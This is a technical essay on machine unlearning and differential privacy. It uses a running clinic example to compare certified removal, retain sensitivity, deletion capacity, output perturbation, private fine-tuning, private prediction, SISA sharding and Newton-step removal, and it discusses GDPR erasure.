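Under differential privacy, a chain of neighbouring datasets links the clinic's dataset to any other, and the model's distribution can change only a little at each link. Unlearning creates no such chain, so the model trained with Alice's record may differ by any amount from the one trained without it, as long as the removal procedure can get from the first to the second. The definition of unlearning also doesn't restrict how much the model reveals about the 999,999 patients whose records stay.

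Private training nevertheless satisfies the definition. If A is (ε, δ)-differentially private, A(D) is already close enough to A(D without x), so M can return the model unchanged. The clinic deletes Alice's record from its database and leaves the model alone. But the guarantee is weak when ε is large. A model trained at ε = 8 satisfies certified removal at ε = 8, even though Alice's record could have made an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely. Guo and colleagues' claim that there is no need to worry about removing training data if the algorithm never memorises it is therefore too generous for large ε.

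Unlearning does not require private training, though. Guo and colleagues' counterexample is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all the training records and gives each new patient the diagnosis of the most similar stored patient. Deleting Alice's record produces the same classifier as training without it, so ε is zero, and the deletion takes almost no time. But the classifier is not at all private, because someone who enters Alice's symptoms gets her diagnosis with certainty while her record is stored, and may get a different one after it is deleted.

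Deleting Alice's example from a nearest-neighbour classifier removes its influence completely, but the classifier doesn't protect her before then. A differentially private model protects her from the day it is released, even if she never requests deletion.

### Retain sensitivity

Because unlearning compares models of the same retained data, it can often manage with less noise than privacy. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, measure the difference with a quantity they call retain sensitivity. For a computation f and retained data R, it is

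the largest value of ‖f(R with Z) − f(R)‖

over all possible sets Z of at most m extra records. Ordinary sensitivity, which they call global, takes the maximum over all pairs of datasets that differ in at most m records. Retain sensitivity keeps R fixed and varies only what the clinic might have removed.

Their simplest example is the median. Suppose the clinic publishes its patients' median hospital bill and caps bills at $100,000. In the worst case, 500,000 bills are zero and 499,999 are $100,000, so the median is zero. One more bill of $100,000 raises it to $50,000, because the median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two. The global sensitivity is therefore $50,000. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian mechanism needs noise with a standard deviation of about $242,000, which makes the published figure useless.

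The clinic's real bills are much closer together. Suppose that without Alice the middle bill is $3,000 and the bills on either side of it are $2,990 and $3,012. Adding Alice's bill, whatever its size, can move the median no higher than $3,006 and no lower than $2,995, so the retain sensitivity is $6. The clinic could then unlearn her bill by publishing the old median plus noise of about $29, without recomputing anything. Recomputing a median is easy, but the method is meant for models that take a lot of computation to retrain. For many common distributions, retain sensitivity falls in inverse proportion to the number of records, while the global sensitivity of the median stays at $50,000.

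A private mechanism can't use the smaller figure, because the amount of noise would then depend on the data and could reveal whether a patient is included. Suppose 500,001 bills are zero and 499,999 are $100,000. Adding or removing any one bill leaves the median at zero, so a clinic that sized its noise to its own data would add none and publish exactly zero. With one more patient, whose bill is $100,000, the median is still zero, but another such bill would raise it to $50,000. The clinic would then add an enormous amount of noise and almost never publish exactly zero, so the noise alone would reveal whether the extra patient is in the data.

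With unlearning, both routes end with the same retained data, so they use the same amount of noise. That amount may reveal something about the patients who stay, but it cannot show whether Alice was ever among them. The clinic must not base the noise on how far the median moved when it removed her bill, because a clinic that never had the bill could not calculate that distance, and the difference in noise would reveal that her bill had been removed.

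The reduction in noise depends on the data. Heinzler and colleagues also considered the weight of a minimum spanning tree, the lowest-weight set of links that connects every point in a network. Retain sensitivity was orders of magnitude below global sensitivity on a network of migration flows, but almost the same on a Bitcoin network. For some statistics, elaborate private algorithms can also add less noise when the data are well behaved, so the comparison with plain output perturbation overstates the gap between the best methods of each kind.

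For trained models, the benefit comes from the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply it rises around its lowest point. If the loss is steep, a few records can't move that point far. A worst-case analysis can use only the curvature λ that a penalty on large weights guarantees for any dataset. Heinzler and colleagues instead use the curvature λ_R that the retained data produce. This multiplies the bound on sensitivity by λ/λ_R for simple convex models, and by (λ/λ_R)³ for a removal method that also corrects the weights using the curvature. If λ_R is ten times λ, the noise falls to a tenth in the first case and a thousandth in the second.

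They tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits, after compressing each image to between 15 and 50 numbers. With a small penalty, noise based on retain sensitivity kept accuracy close to that of a retrained model, while noise based on the worst case made the predictions little better than guessing. These models are small and convex, and nobody has yet shown how to compute retain sensitivity efficiently for a large neural network.

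Retain sensitivity also gives a stronger unlearning guarantee for some models that are already private. Suppose a clinic made a model private at ε = 2 with Gaussian noise sized to the global sensitivity, and the retain sensitivity is a tenth of the global sensitivity. Then the unchanged model satisfies unlearning at ε = 0.2 for one deletion and at ε = 2 for ten deletions.

### How many deletions private training covers

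If several patients ask to have their data deleted, the private model has to be close to one trained without any of them. Group privacy guarantees this, but the guarantee weakens with every request. At ε = 0.1 per patient, ten deletions give ε = 1. The total includes every deletion since the model was trained, so the clinic can't reset it each month. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an old informal standard for deletion that requires only differential privacy strong enough to cover all the deleted users as a group.

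Alice's own protection is stronger than the total suggests, because the model stays within her ε of one trained on every record but hers, however many other patients leave. The weaker group guarantee matters for information the departing patients share, such as a family's hereditary disease.

To cover m deletions at a total of ε, the clinic can train at ε/m per patient, which requires more noise and lowers accuracy. Sekhari and colleagues measure this tradeoff with deletion capacity, the largest number of records a method can unlearn while the model's expected excess error stays below a chosen limit α. Excess error is the model's average loss on new patients minus the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could achieve. The definition assumes the worst choice of forget set, so the error must stay below α even if the most informative patients' records are deleted.

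For private training with no removal step, Huang and Canonne show that deletion capacity is of the order of

m ≈ n × ε × α / √(d × ln(1/δ))

where n is the number of records and d the number of weights. The result holds for convex losses that cannot change too quickly as the weights move.

The formula comes from setting the excess error due to noise equal to α and solving for m. That error is about m√(d ln(1/δ))/(εn). It grows with m because hiding m records takes about m times as much noise as hiding one, and with √d because the length of a noise vector with d entries is proportional to √d. It shrinks as n grows because each record has a smaller share of the result. The limited sample adds a separate error of about 1/√n.

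With n = 1,000,000, ε = 1, α = 0.1, d = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the numerator is 100,000 and the denominator is about 372, so the capacity is about 270 deletions, or 0.027% of the records. The true figure could be several times larger or smaller, because the formula leaves out constant factors. The capacity doubles when the number of patients doubles and halves when the number of weights quadruples. With a billion weights, the formula gives less than one deletion, although it does not strictly apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

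Huang and Canonne also prove that this approach cannot do better in general. If an algorithm that hides any group of m records is run on a dataset of n records in which every record appears m times, it hides each distinct record, as an ordinary private algorithm does, but has only n/m distinct records to learn from. Earlier work established a lower bound on a private algorithm's error with so little data, and the capacity limit follows from that bound. The proof needs δ to be somewhat smaller than 1/n, so δ = 10⁻⁶ is borderline for a million patients. At δ = 10⁻⁹, the capacity is about 220.

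The limit is stated for every removal method that stores only the model, but a narrower reading is safer because the proof concerns algorithms that are private for groups. A method that uses the records it has to forget can sometimes do much better. If the clinic publishes the exact average of a million bills, it can remove Alice's bill by multiplying the average by a million, subtracting her bill and dividing by 999,999. This gives the exact average of the remaining bills, and the clinic needs none of them to calculate it.

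The same trick doesn't work for a median. The bills 1, 5 and 9 have a median of 5, and so do the bills 4, 5 and 9. Removing the 9 changes the median to 3 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so a procedure that has only the old median and the removed bill can't compute the new median. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) derives general limits from examples of this kind. It shows that a model that can handle arbitrary deletions on its own may have to store more about its training data than an ordinarily trained model would, and so could also leak more.

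### What the retained data make possible

A clinic that still has its other patients' records can unlearn far more. In *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) study a simple method. When a deletion request arrives, the program continues training from the old weights on only the retained data until the loss is very close to its minimum. It then adds a little Gaussian noise to the weights.

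The deletion capacity of this method is on the order of n√α, or about 316,000 of the clinic's million patients at α = 0.1, and doesn't depend on the number of weights. This result requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. For such losses, Huang and Canonne's formula has √α in place of α, so the 316,000 should be compared with about 850 deletions rather than 270.

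The advantage is still enormous, but it belongs to the retained data more than to this particular method. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, corrected an error in the accuracy analysis of Allouah and colleagues and then compared the main approaches. They found that plain retraining has an excess error of the order of

1/n + (m/n)²

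which gives the same capacity of n√α. The first term is the usual sampling error. The second arises because the definition allows the worst forget set. If the m patients with the highest bills all leave, even a perfectly retrained estimate of the average bill will be too low for future patients.

The formulas give the following excess errors for the clinic, in millionths, with ε = 1, 10,000 weights and all constant factors set to one. The first row uses Huang and Canonne's result at δ = 10⁻⁶, and the other rows use results from Regehr and colleagues.

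| Method | One deletion | 1,000 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Private training, model left unchanged | 1.1 | 140,000 |
| Retraining from scratch | 1 | 2 |
| Continuing from the old weights, then adding noise | 1 | 2 |
| One curvature-based correction, then adding noise | 1 | 100 |
| Best possible | 1 | 2 |

Only the orders of magnitude are meaningful here. In a simple model trained on a million records, private training loses almost no accuracy if it has to cover one deletion request, but it is not a viable alternative to retraining if it has to cover a thousand.

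The last row is the main result of Regehr and colleagues. They prove that, for these losses, no certified method can have an excess error much below

1/n + (m/n)² × e^(−2ε/(d+2))

and they give an algorithm that comes within a factor depending on how unevenly the loss curves. The exponential factor is close to 1 unless ε is at least comparable to d. For a model with 10,000 weights, that would mean an ε in the thousands, which protects nobody. At any useful ε, then, a removal method for a model of this size can save time compared with retraining, but it can't be substantially more accurate. Continuing from the old weights does save time, though only by a logarithmic factor.

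For models with very few weights, the algorithm shows how little a large ε guarantees. Suppose the clinic publishes a single number, and let r be the farthest that permitted deletions could have moved it. At ε = 8, the algorithm answers a deletion request with a number within 0.14r of the old one more than 99.7% of the time, so it usually returns nearly the old result, with the deleted patients still in it. It satisfies the definition because, when there is nothing to delete, it occasionally returns a random number from a range wide enough to include every possible old result. The definition then allows an outcome that is rare without Alice to be almost 3,000 times as common with her. A clinic could therefore use the algorithm to issue a valid certificate for a removal that has barely happened, although Regehr and colleagues did not design it for cheating.

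Unusual records can also make unlearning slow. Allouah and colleagues prove that, for some losses, one record very unlike the rest can move the trained weights as far as an adversary chooses. Continuing from those weights can then take longer than retraining from scratch. Alice's record might cause this problem because her illness is rare. Allouah and colleagues limit the influence of such records during training. For each weight, the program sorts the examples' gradients, discards a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. This resembles clipping in DP-SGD but adds no noise, so the trained model isn't private. It only gives the removal procedure a good starting point. In an experiment with artificial data, unlearning without this precaution could be ten times slower.

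Most of these methods, including retraining, require the clinic to keep the other patients' records for as long as deletion requests might arrive. The curvature-based correction designed by Sekhari and colleagues needs only a stored summary of the data, and according to Allouah and colleagues its size is of the order of d², however many patients there are. Thieves could steal the records, and a summary can also leak information. A privately trained model needs neither the records nor a summary after training. Huang and Canonne describe its deletion capacity as a bonus for an organisation that has already accepted lower accuracy in exchange for privacy, not as a reason to choose private training when deletion is the only concern. That seems right for the clinic. If it wants a private model anyway and expects thirty requests a year, it may be able to leave the model unchanged for several years,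 but if it expects thousands it will need the retained records or a summary of them.

### Whether "almost indistinguishable" counts as erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased under certain conditions, but it does not mention ε or retraining. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), a technical paper and not a legal authority, argues that the law requires less than exact or certified unlearning. Anonymous information is not personal data, so on this view an organisation can satisfy a request by anonymising the data instead of removing its influence on the model. A model trained with a small ε might then need no change. The argument depends on the model being anonymous, which is hard to defend at ε = 8 because the guarantee barely limits membership inference.

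The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, stated in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators should judge each case by whether the likelihood of extracting people's data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. This test concerns how much personal data can be obtained from a model, not how closely the model resembles a retrained one, and the opinion sets no threshold for ε. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for everything Alice contributed would be strong evidence for the clinic, whereas ε = 8 for each sentence of her notes would be weak evidence. Neither guarantee would entitle the clinic to ignore her request to erase the original record from its database.

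## Whether differential privacy can be added after training

Suppose the clinic trained its model in the ordinary way, without clipping or noise, and only later decided that its patients should have the guarantee. It would like to make the finished model private without training again. For a neural network, nobody knows how to do this and still have a useful model, for the following reasons:

1. Differential privacy is a property of a procedure, not of one set of weights.
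2. Ordinary training sets no limit on how far one record can move the weights.
3. Later processing preserves an existing guarantee but cannot create one, unless it adds enough noise to hide the largest effect that any record could have had.
4. Private fine-tuning of the finished model covers only the fine-tuning data.

Some simpler models need very little noise, so the clinic can add the guarantee to them after training. A neural network would need so much that the noise would ruin the model.

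### The same weights from two procedures

Suppose the clinic publishes that 1,300 of its patients have a rare disease. The guarantee applies if the clinic got this figure by adding Gaussian noise to the true count, but not if it published the true count, which happened to be 1,300. Similarly, DP-SGD and ordinary training could produce identical weights, and nobody could tell from the weights which method produced them.

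A differential privacy guarantee for the published model must cover the whole procedure that produces it from the patient records, including the original training. The clinic therefore cannot claim the guarantee by copying its trained weights into a program that ignores the records and always prints those weights, even though that program on its own is perfectly private, with ε = 0.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) makes a parallel point about unlearning. In its example, a dishonest clinic wants to claim it has retrained without Alice's record but keep the old model. The clinic has a log of every training step. For each step whose batch included her record, it draws many other batches that leave her out, computes the step each would have produced, and writes the closest match to the original step into the log.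 The log now describes a training run without Alice that ends at the old weights.

They tested this on single steps in the training of LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitute step typically ended about 10⁻⁶ from the original. When they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance was still below 10⁻⁴. Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so an auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies and might well accept such a log. Large batches make the forgery easier because the average gradient of a large batch depends little on which examples are in it.

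Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be defined only for an algorithm, and compare this to the reasoning behind differential privacy. They are right that neither the weights nor a log of this kind can prove what the clinic did. But the forged log doesn't show that Alice's record had no influence, because the clinic found the substitute batches by comparing them with steps it had computed from her record. The claim that training without Alice could produce a model is also much weaker than the claim that it would do so almost as often. Certified unlearning requires the stronger claim, so forgery doesn't refute its definition, but someone has to check that the clinic ran the certified algorithm.

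### What ordinary training leaves unlimited

Without clipping, one patient's gradient can be of any size, and every later step starts from weights that it has moved.

The randomness in ordinary training does not make simple models differentially private if they are trained to the end. If the loss has a single lowest point, every run reaches it, whatever the starting values and batches. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that this solution is not differentially private for any ε. Replacing one record can move the lowest point, so training can no longer produce the model it was previously certain to produce.

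Training a neural network produces different weights in different runs, but nobody has proved that this variation hides every possible record, and attacks suggest that it does not. Knolle and colleagues found that membership inference on ordinary models is close to perfect for some patients. An attack that detects a patient 90% of the time, with a 0.1% false positive rate, rules out every ε below about 6.8 if δ is negligible.

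The clinic could retrain without Alice's record and find that the weights hardly change. That would reassure Alice, but differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, and the clinic would have tested only one. The clinic also couldn't use the measured change to decide how much noise to add, because the amount of noise could reveal information about the records, as it did with the median hospital bill.

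### Noise on the finished weights

By the post-processing theorem, changing a differentially private model without using its training data again cannot weaken its guarantee. The theorem does not give a guarantee to a model trained without one. Rounding such a model's weights, for example, may make some attacks harder, but it can still leave a visible difference between training with and without a record. If Alice's record moves a weight from 0.784 to 0.786, rounding to two decimals gives 0.78 without her record and 0.79 with it.

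In output perturbation, the clinic trains the model as usual and then adds random noise to every weight. If the noise is large enough, the noisy models have nearly the same distribution with Alice's record as without it, so training and noise together satisfy the definition of differential privacy even though training alone does not.

To choose how much noise to add, the clinic needs to know the sensitivity of the whole training procedure. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes computing that sensitivity as often intractable for deep networks.

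The clinic can always impose a crude limit by treating all the finished weights as one long vector and clipping it to norm C, as DP-SGD does with a gradient. Two clipped models can then be at most 2C apart, when they point in opposite directions. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use this method as a baseline. With a sensitivity of 2C, the Gaussian formula gives a standard deviation of

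σ = 2C × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is about 9.7C for each weight. In a model with a million weights, the noise vector's norm is about √1,000,000 = 1,000 times that, or 9,700C. The model's own norm is at most C, so the noise is at least 9,700 times as large.

Changing the settings doesn't make the model usable. A smaller C shrinks the noise and the model together. Balle and Wang's exact condition reduces the factor from 9,700 to about 7,500. ε would have to be about two million for the noise to be only as long as the model.

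The noise is so large because it hides much more than Alice's record. After clipping, any two models are at most 2C apart, even if they were trained on entirely different patients. Noise large enough to hide that distance would give the published weights nearly the same distribution whichever million records the clinic used, so the published model would have learned almost nothing from them.

Adding less noise would require a proof that one record has a much smaller effect on the weights. To keep the length of the noise vector to a tenth of C in a model with a million weights, the clinic would have to prove that no record can move the weights by more than about 0.00002C. Such a proof is hard to imagine for ordinary training of a deep network. Thudi and colleagues note that even tiny hardware errors accumulate during training, so runs from the same starting values can end at very different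 weights.

Koloskova and colleagues tested output perturbation on a network with about 20,000 weights that classifies small photographs. They wanted to unlearn a random tenth of the data, so they could add the noise and then retrain the network on the other nine tenths. It reached 50% accuracy after 25 passes through the data, while a network trained from scratch needed 30 passes. What the original network had learned probably contributed little to this saving, because with the amount of noise the formula gives, someone shown either the noisy weights or the noise alone could tell which it was only about 52% of the time. The saving may simply come from different starting values.

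A clinic that wants differential privacy for all its patients can't repair a noisy model with extra training, because that training would use the remaining patients' records without protection. Unlearning allows this repair, and Koloskova and colleagues got better results by spreading the noise over many training steps on the retained data.

### Models for which late noise works

Suppose instead the clinic trains a logistic regression, which multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a weight, adds the results into a score and turns the score into a probability of disease. The clinic scales the measurements so that each patient's list has a norm of at most 1, and adds a penalty of (Λ/2) × ‖w‖² to the average loss, where w is the list of weights and Λ is a constant set to 0.01. The penalty keeps the weights small and gives the loss a single lowest point.

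Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that replacing one of n records moves this lowest point by at most

2 / (nΛ)

In the proof, each patient's loss has a gradient of norm at most 1, and averaging divides it by n, so replacing a record changes the overall gradient by at most 2/n. The penalty makes the gradient grow by at least Λ for every unit of distance from the lowest point, so replacing a record can move that point by at most 2/(nΛ).

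For a million patients, the sensitivity is 2 × 10⁻⁴. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.001. Each patient's measurements have a norm of at most 1, so the noise in the score also has a standard deviation of at most 0.001, however many weights there are. A predicted probability of 50% would typically become something like 50.02%.

With only 1,000 patients, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the noise in the score can have a standard deviation of 0.97. A prediction of 50% could easily become 27% or 73%. A larger Λ would reduce the noise but also pull all the weights towards zero, making the model less responsive to symptoms.

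The result also holds beyond logistic regression. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, prove a bound of 2L/(μn) for any average of strongly convex losses, where L limits the norm of each gradient and μ is the least curvature of the loss. The bound shrinks as n grows because the losses are averaged. If the clinic instead trained the model to minimize its loss on the worst-predicted patient, one record could determine the whole result. The bound would then be 2L/μ, or 200 for L = 1 and μ = 0.01, regardless of the number of patients.

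These bounds apply to the exact lowest point, but real training stops a little short of it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, therefore analysed ordinary stochastic gradient descent with noise added only at the end. They compared two runs that go through the records in the same order and differ only in Alice's record. If the loss is convex and smooth and the learning rate η is small enough, a step on anyone else's record cannot move the two sets of weights further apart. Each pass includes one step on Alice's record, which can widen the gap by at most 2ηL, so after k passes the gap is at most 2kηL.

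With a strongly convex loss, the steps on other records also bring the two runs closer together. If the learning rate falls on a suitable schedule, the final gap is at most 2L divided by the product of the curvature and the number of records, the same bound as for the exact minimum. Wu and colleagues added their method to a database system without changing its training code. On several datasets, its models were up to four times as accurate as those from two earlier private versions of stochastic gradient descent, which added noise at every step.

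The argument does not hold for neural networks because their losses are not convex, so a training step on the same record can move two nearby models further apart. If each step could widen the gap by 0.1%, 10,000 steps could multiply an early difference by about 22,000.

*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives a way to calculate limits for some neural networks. As the network trains, the method computes a range for each weight that is certain to contain its value if up to k records had been different. It clips every entry of every gradient and assumes that the changed records push each weight as far as clipping allows. The paper calls adding noise to the result "post-training privatization", but the clinic would have had to clip the gradients and compute the ranges during training, so it cannot use the method on a model it has already trained without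 them.

The noise must also not reveal how sensitive the clinic's own dataset is, so they use smooth sensitivity, an idea from earlier work by Kobbi Nissim and colleagues. For every possible dataset, it multiplies the largest effect of one record by e^(−βk), where k is the number of changes between that dataset and the real one, and then takes the maximum. Distant datasets therefore count for less, and the noise changes only gradually from one dataset to the next. For a single release of a model with p weights, β can be at most ε/(6p). With a million weights and ε = 1, the effect in a dataset a million changes away is reduced by only about 15%, so the reduction hardly helps a large network.

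The full algorithm adds noise at chosen points during training and at the end. On handwritten digits and film reviews, it beat DP-SGD at small ε when both used the same batch size and learning rate. DP-SGD does best with very large batches, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better when each uses its own best settings.

So the clinic can add noise late if it can prove a limit on how much one record can change the trained model, and if it has never released the original model. The proof can come after training because it concerns the procedure, not the particular records. But the clinic has to know exactly what its program did, including the learning rate, the penalty and the scaling of the measurements. It must also account for earlier choices that depended on the records, such as trying ten values of Λ and keeping the one that worked best on patient records. Chaudhuri and colleagues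 give a separate private method for choosing Λ.

If the insurer has already downloaded the exact weights, publishing a noisy copy does not remove the information the insurer has. Answers from the exact model also count as a release, because they depend on the records and noise added later does not protect them.

### Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model

Many developers take a model pretrained in the ordinary way on public data, then fine-tune it on sensitive records with DP-SGD. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that several language models lost only modest accuracy when fine-tuned privately. The gain over private training from scratch can be large. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) compare ImageNet results in *Position*. Private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while a model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

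Private fine-tuning gives the full protection of the stated ε to a patient whose illness appears only in the clinic's notes. But the proof compares fine-tuning with and without Alice's notes, starting from the same pretrained model each time. If a letter about her was in the pretraining data, it influenced the starting weights in both cases, so the comparison does not measure the letter's effect. *VaultGemma* gives this as a reason for private pretraining. It states that private fine-tuning "does not retroactively erase" what a model has already memorised, and warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

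The same gap appears if the clinic fine-tunes its own ordinary model privately on the same million records. Alice's record affects the final weights through both the original training, which put no limit on its influence, and the private fine-tuning. Composition adds the two privacy losses, so a finite ε for the second stage does not limit the total. The noise in DP-SGD may hide some of what the original training left in the weights. To rely on that, the clinic would have to prove that the noise hides the largest possible difference between starting models trained with and without Alice's record, which the usual privacy accounting doesn't establish.

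Tramèr and colleagues object to calling these models "privacy-preserving" because there is "absolutely no privacy" for the pretraining data. People often publish information for a limited purpose, such as an email address on a research paper, and others may publish information about them without their knowledge. ImageNet contains nudity and pictures of children, and the owners of another collection, with 80 million web images, withdrew it for privacy reasons. If a model outputs Alice's letter, she would probably still object even if the letter came from the unprotected pretraining data.

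They also doubt that the accuracy figures apply to clinics. Every category in CIFAR-10, a common test of private fine-tuning, also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet can already recognise cats and aeroplanes. Medical data are less like the web. One large model trained on web images scored 59.6% on a test with medical images, only slightly better than guessing. That model had no fine-tuning on medical images, so the result does not show that private fine-tuning would fail, but it suggests that a clinic should expect a smaller benefit than the ImageNet results would imply.

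Their criticism seems to me to be about the label more than the method, which is sound if the clinic states which data the guarantee covers. The clinic could also start from a model whose pretraining data contain little sensitive information. Tramèr and colleagues suggest carefully edited sources such as Wikipedia, or data whose owners have agreed to this use, but they leave open whether such data would work equally well.

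### Noise on the model's answers

The clinic could also keep the weights unchanged and secret, and add noise to each answer. This is called private prediction, and it works with a model trained in the ordinary way. The guarantee limits what the insurer can learn about Alice from the published answers. The weights are still as revealing as before, and anyone who steals them can attack them directly.

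The privacy losses also add up, so a hundred answers at ε = 0.1 can have a total loss of as much as ε = 10. If the clinic knows nothing about the model's sensitivity, it must assume that Alice's record could change a predicted probability from 0 to 1. Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 then has a typical size of 10, which makes the noisy probability useless. According to Ghitu and Wicker, private prediction with worst-case noise generally loses more accuracy than private training.

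Training many models can reduce the noise needed. In Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), the clinic might split its patients into 100 groups and train one ordinary model on each. The models then vote on each new patient's diagnosis. Alice's record is in only one group, so it can change only one vote. If 90 models vote for pneumonia, adding noise of a few votes will almost never change the winner. If the clinic has a single finished model, there is only one vote, and Alice's record might change it.

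The clinic can also use the noisy votes to label public records that have no diagnosis, then train a new model on those records. The new model is differentially private because post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the clinic can publish its weights. The ordinary models that produced the votes are still not private.

Another way is to prove that a particular answer is stable. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes such proofs from ranges for the weights, as Ghitu and Wicker do. Suppose the ranges show that changing any 20 records could not alter a yes-or-no answer. At ε = 2, the scale of the noise can then be about 0.003, compared with 0.5 if the clinic has to assume that changing one record could alter the answer. The smaller noise comes from a distribution with heavier tails, so it is occasionally much larger than its scale. The ranges again have to come from training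 with clipped gradients, so even this form of private prediction needs preparation before the model is finished.

Private prediction suits a clinic that answers a limited number of questions through a service it controls. It does not protect a model that the clinic shares with other hospitals, and it does not remove a patient's influence from the weights.

### Deleting the stored record

Finally, the clinic might delete Alice's record from its database and say that her data are gone. Koloskova and colleagues call deletion from storage insufficient when the information remains in a trained model. Deletion still prevents thieves from stealing the record and keeps it out of the clinic's next model. If the clinic had trained privately with a small ε, deleting the record could be enough.

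Deletion doesn't change an ordinary model's weights or the procedure that produced them. The insurer's membership attack requires only the model and the insurer's existing copy of Alice's blood results, so it will work exactly as well after the deletion as before.

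## Removing an example from a model trained without guarantees

To remove Alice's influence, the clinic has to change the model itself. The clinic's options depend on whether it prepared for deletions during training, whether it still has the other patients' records, how much noise it can add while keeping the model useful, and how much computing power it has available.

### Retraining all or part of the model

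Retraining from scratch on the other 999,999 records works for every kind of model and needs no preparation or noise. However, the clinic must keep the records, and thirty requests a year could mean thirty full training runs. The clinic can handle a month's requests in one run, but Alice's record then continues to influence the model until that run.

Faster exact methods require the model to be trained differently from the start. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a method, proposed by Cao and Yang in 2015, in which the algorithm learns from a small number of sums over the data instead of from the individual records. Suppose the clinic predicts pneumonia from counts, such as how many pneumonia patients had a fever. To remove Alice, the program subtracts her from each count that includes her and recalculates the predictions. This doesn't work for gradient descent, because each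 gradient depends on weights that earlier records have already changed.

For neural networks, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The clinic might split its patients into 20 shards of 50,000 and train a separate model on each. The models never exchange updates, and the clinic combines their answers, for example by a vote. To remove Alice's record, the clinic retrains the model for her shard without it and keeps the other 19, which her record never influenced. SISA resembles PATE without the noise, so it gives Alice no privacy before she asks to be removed.

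The program can shorten retraining further by dividing each shard into slices, for example ten. It trains on the first, saves the weights, adds the second, trains on both, and so on. If Alice is in the seventh slice, the program can start retraining from the weights it saved just before adding that slice. The clinic also has to destroy the copies saved after that point. This shortens retraining only modestly because the later stages use the most data. If every stage makes the same number of passes, retraining with ten slices takes on average 70% as long as training the shard from the start, and more slices cannot bring the average below two thirds.

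A single request therefore requires about 3.5% as much training as the original run. The advantage shrinks when requests affect several shards at once, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out. Twenty requests from random patients would affect about 13 of the 20 shards, and sixty would affect about 19. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that a clinic can reduce retraining if it knows in advance which records people are likely to withdraw, perhaps by putting them in the same few shards.

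Using more shards reduces the retraining each deletion requires, but each model then learns from fewer patients. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning*, SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks, while complex ones need methods such as transfer learning, where each model starts from one already trained on other data. Accuracy is likely to drop most for rare illnesses. If five patients in the million have Alice's illness, most of the 20 models will be trained on no cases of it, and they will outvote the few that are trained on one.

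### The Newton update

For a model such as logistic regression, a single calculation can replace most of the retraining. Training ends where the gradients of all the records and of the penalty add up to zero. Without Alice's record, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, so the lowest point of the remaining loss is somewhere else. Guo and colleagues estimate its position with one step of Newton's method:

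w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

w* is the list of trained weights, and w⁻ is the corrected list. Δ is the gradient, at w*, of Alice's part of the loss, including her share of the penalty. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining records. It gives how each entry of the gradient changes with each weight, so its inverse can be used to find the change in weights that would cancel a nonzero gradient.

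Suppose the model is a single number w that minimises the sum of ½(w − bill)² over three bills of $100, $200 and $600. The minimum is at their average, w* = 300. To remove the $600 bill, the program computes Δ = 300 − 600 = −300. Each remaining bill contributes 1 to H, so H = 2 and w⁻ = 300 + (−300)/2 = 150, which is exactly the average of the other two bills.

The step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, so for least-squares regression it achieves exact unlearning without noise. In logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, and the step leaves a small gradient where retraining would leave none. Guo and colleagues prove that the norm of this leftover gradient is at most

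4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where C limits each record's gradient, γ limits how fast the curvature can change, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of records. If the clinic scales each patient's measurements to a norm of at most 1, then C = 1 and γ = 1/4. With a million patients and λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01, while Alice's record alone can contribute a gradient of norm 1. With 10,000 patients the bound rises to 1, which is too loose to help, but a second bound, calculated from the actual records, is much tighter in practice.

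Even a tiny leftover is a clue. An insurer who knew all the other records could compute the gradient at the published weights, find that it isn't zero and conclude that the clinic had removed somebody. Its direction might also reveal something about the missing record. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss during training:

training loss = ordinary loss + b·w

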